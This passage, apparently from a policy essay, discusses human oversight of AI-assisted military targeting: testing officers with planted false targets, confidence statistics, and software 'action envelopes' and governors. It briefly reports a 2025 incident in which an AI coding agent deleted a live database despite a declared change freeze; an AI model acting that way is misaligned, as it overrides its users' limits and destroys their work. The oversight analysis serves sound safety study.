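| Workload ceiling | No figure | None |
| Refusal | People must feel safe to discuss problems with an AI system | A reminder that "You can say no", but no procedure to protect a refusal |
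| Stop order | A system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must leave service, but there is no time limit for stopping an attack | None |
| Record | Named people for each responsibility | A review after the strike that records the model, score, checks and data warnings |
| Planted errors | None | None |

The second officer checks riskier strikes for mistakes, but the only time limit on that check is a maximum delay, which keeps the strike fast. A unit that adopts the procedure should add a minimum time for the check, or accept that some strikes will miss their window.

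The Australian article also recommends that Australia's defence department publish a grid of standards covering five phases of targeting, three speeds of decision and three roles for AI. All 45 boxes in the grid are empty in the article. JSP 936, by contrast, requires projects to set standards but gives operators no routine to follow. An armed force could combine the two by requiring each project to fill in the boxes that apply to it and then testing units against those standards.

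### Planting false targets

The most direct way to test whether officers catch wrong targets is to mix known false nominations with real ones and count how many of the false ones the officers refuse. Airports test security screeners this way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both the automatic monitors and the people, which would show whether the whole process works.

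Suppose testers plant 59 independent errors and an officer catches all of them. If the officer's true catch rate were 95%, the chance of this would be 0.95 to the power 59, or 4.8%, and it would be smaller for any lower rate. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the catch rate is at least 95%. Catching all of 58 errors would not quite be enough, because 0.95 to the power 58 is 5.1%.

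| Planted errors | Missed | Lowest catch rate consistent with the result, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 74% |
| 59 | 0 | 95% |
| 59 | 1 | 92% |
| 93 | 1 | 95% |
| 299 | 0 | 99% |

If the pass mark is 59 out of 59, an officer who catches 98% of errors would pass only 30% of the time, so the testers might prefer a longer test that permits a few misses. They also need to count refusals of valid targets, because an officer who refuses every target will catch all 59 errors.

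If six officers share 60 planted errors equally and catch them all, the team has done well, but each officer's ten catches show only that their own detection rate is at least 74%. The errors must also vary in type, because a test using 59 buildings with outdated labels would show very little about whether an officer would recognise a decoy radar.

The calculation applies only to conditions like those of the test, and real operations may differ in several ways:

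- **Fatigue.** Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, note that fatigue and cognitive overload slow drone crews and cause errors. Suppose an officer catches 98% of errors for eight hours and 70% for the next four. The average for the shift is about 89%, but testers who go home after eight hours will never see the drop.
- **Awareness of the test.** Officers who expect planted errors will probably look harder. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites a medical precedent for secrecy, in which samples with known but undisclosed results go in alongside those of real patients. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends keeping test sets secret and rotating them.
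- **Unfamiliar conditions.** A good score on desert images says little about a city. Testers can also plant only mistakes they have thought of, and before 2003 they might not have thought of an allied Tornado on its way home.

Keeping the test secret also makes it slower. A reviewer who sees seven nominations an hour sees 56 in an eight-hour shift. If one in twenty is a planted false nomination, planting 59 takes about 21 shifts, and engineers may have retrained the model by then. Planting them more often would shorten the test but also reveal it to the reviewer.

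A false target planted as a test must never reach a real weapon. The testers therefore need a block further down the chain that officers can't see, and they have to test that block first. Planting false targets is safest during an exercise, but that is also when officers most expect them.

### Software that blocks forbidden actions

Software can enforce some limits without relying on anyone's attention. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an early example, the "ethical governor", in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The governor would sit between the weapon and the part of the robot that plans attacks. Before any lethal action, it would check the plan against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the plan broke one, or if the robot's orders didn't call for the attack, the weapon would not fire.

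Engineers already build simpler limits into civilian aircraft and cars. Geofencing keeps a drone inside a permitted area, and flight envelope protection stops a pilot's commands from taking an aircraft outside safe limits. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider moral limits the hardest to enforce, because people disagree about them and can't easily express them as quantities.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes a 2025 incident that shows why a technical barrier is better than an instruction. An AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its users had declared a freeze on changes. The company then separated test data from live data and added a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

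*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that an accountable person set an "action envelope" in advance. The machine acts at full speed inside the envelope, and people audit the results. These actions must be reversible, which rules out missile strikes. Anything outside the envelope either needs approval or is unavailable to the machine. The paper notes that physical systems would need separate treatment, and it reports no experiments.

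A check for the radar-hunting drone could permit an attack only if all of these are true:

- The signal matches type K with a score of at least 95%.
- The position is inside the box, and the time is before 04:00.
- d − e > 1,000 metres, where d is the recorded distance to the nearest protected site and e is the possible error in the radar's position.

If the radar appears to be 1,100 metres from the hospital but its position could be wrong by 200 metres, the check uses a distance of 900 metres and blocks the attack. Engineers may be able to prove mathematically that the program never permits an attack when any of these conditions is false. But such a proof applies only to the rules as written, and it depends on assumptions about the hardware.

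The proof also can't establish that the inputs are true. If nobody has added a new clinic to the list of protected sites, d is the distance to the nearest listed site, perhaps 4 kilometres away, and the check passes. In Minab, the target database reportedly still labelled the school as part of a naval base, so even a flawless rule against attacking schools would not have been triggered.

After the Minab strike, targeting experts suggested an automatic check against public maps. This could catch such an error if the map and the database don't share a source. But an enemy could add false schools to the map, so a person would need a new image to tell which record is right.

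### Does a good score show good judgement?

Timers and logs capture only outward signs of judgement, because an officer can leave a file open for six minutes without reading it and paste the same reason into every record. Planted errors are better evidence, because the officer has to find them. But officers may learn the testers' habits, especially if their careers depend on the score. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks and proxy measures or is largely conceptual. There is therefore very little evidence that a good test score carries over to a real operation.

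Testers also need to know the right answer before they can plant an error. They can know that a building is a school, but they have no established answer to whether destroying a radar is worth two civilian lives.

They can, however, apply the tracking condition to the officer. They could present four versions of the same strike on different days, varying whether two or twenty civilian deaths are expected and whether the bomber raid is going ahead or has been cancelled. An officer who approves all four is almost certainly not weighing the harm against the military advantage. If the answers change with these facts, the officer is at least responding to the right ones, but may be giving them the wrong weight.

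Measurable requirements are therefore much better at exposing missing judgement than at proving that judgement is sound. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* argues that operators who never override a machine with a known error rate aren't reviewing its work. If software is wrong 2% of the time and an officer has approved 500 nominations in a row, the chance that all 500 were right is about 1 in 24,000. An inspector can conclude from the log and the error rate that at least one wrong target was almost certainly approved, without knowing which.
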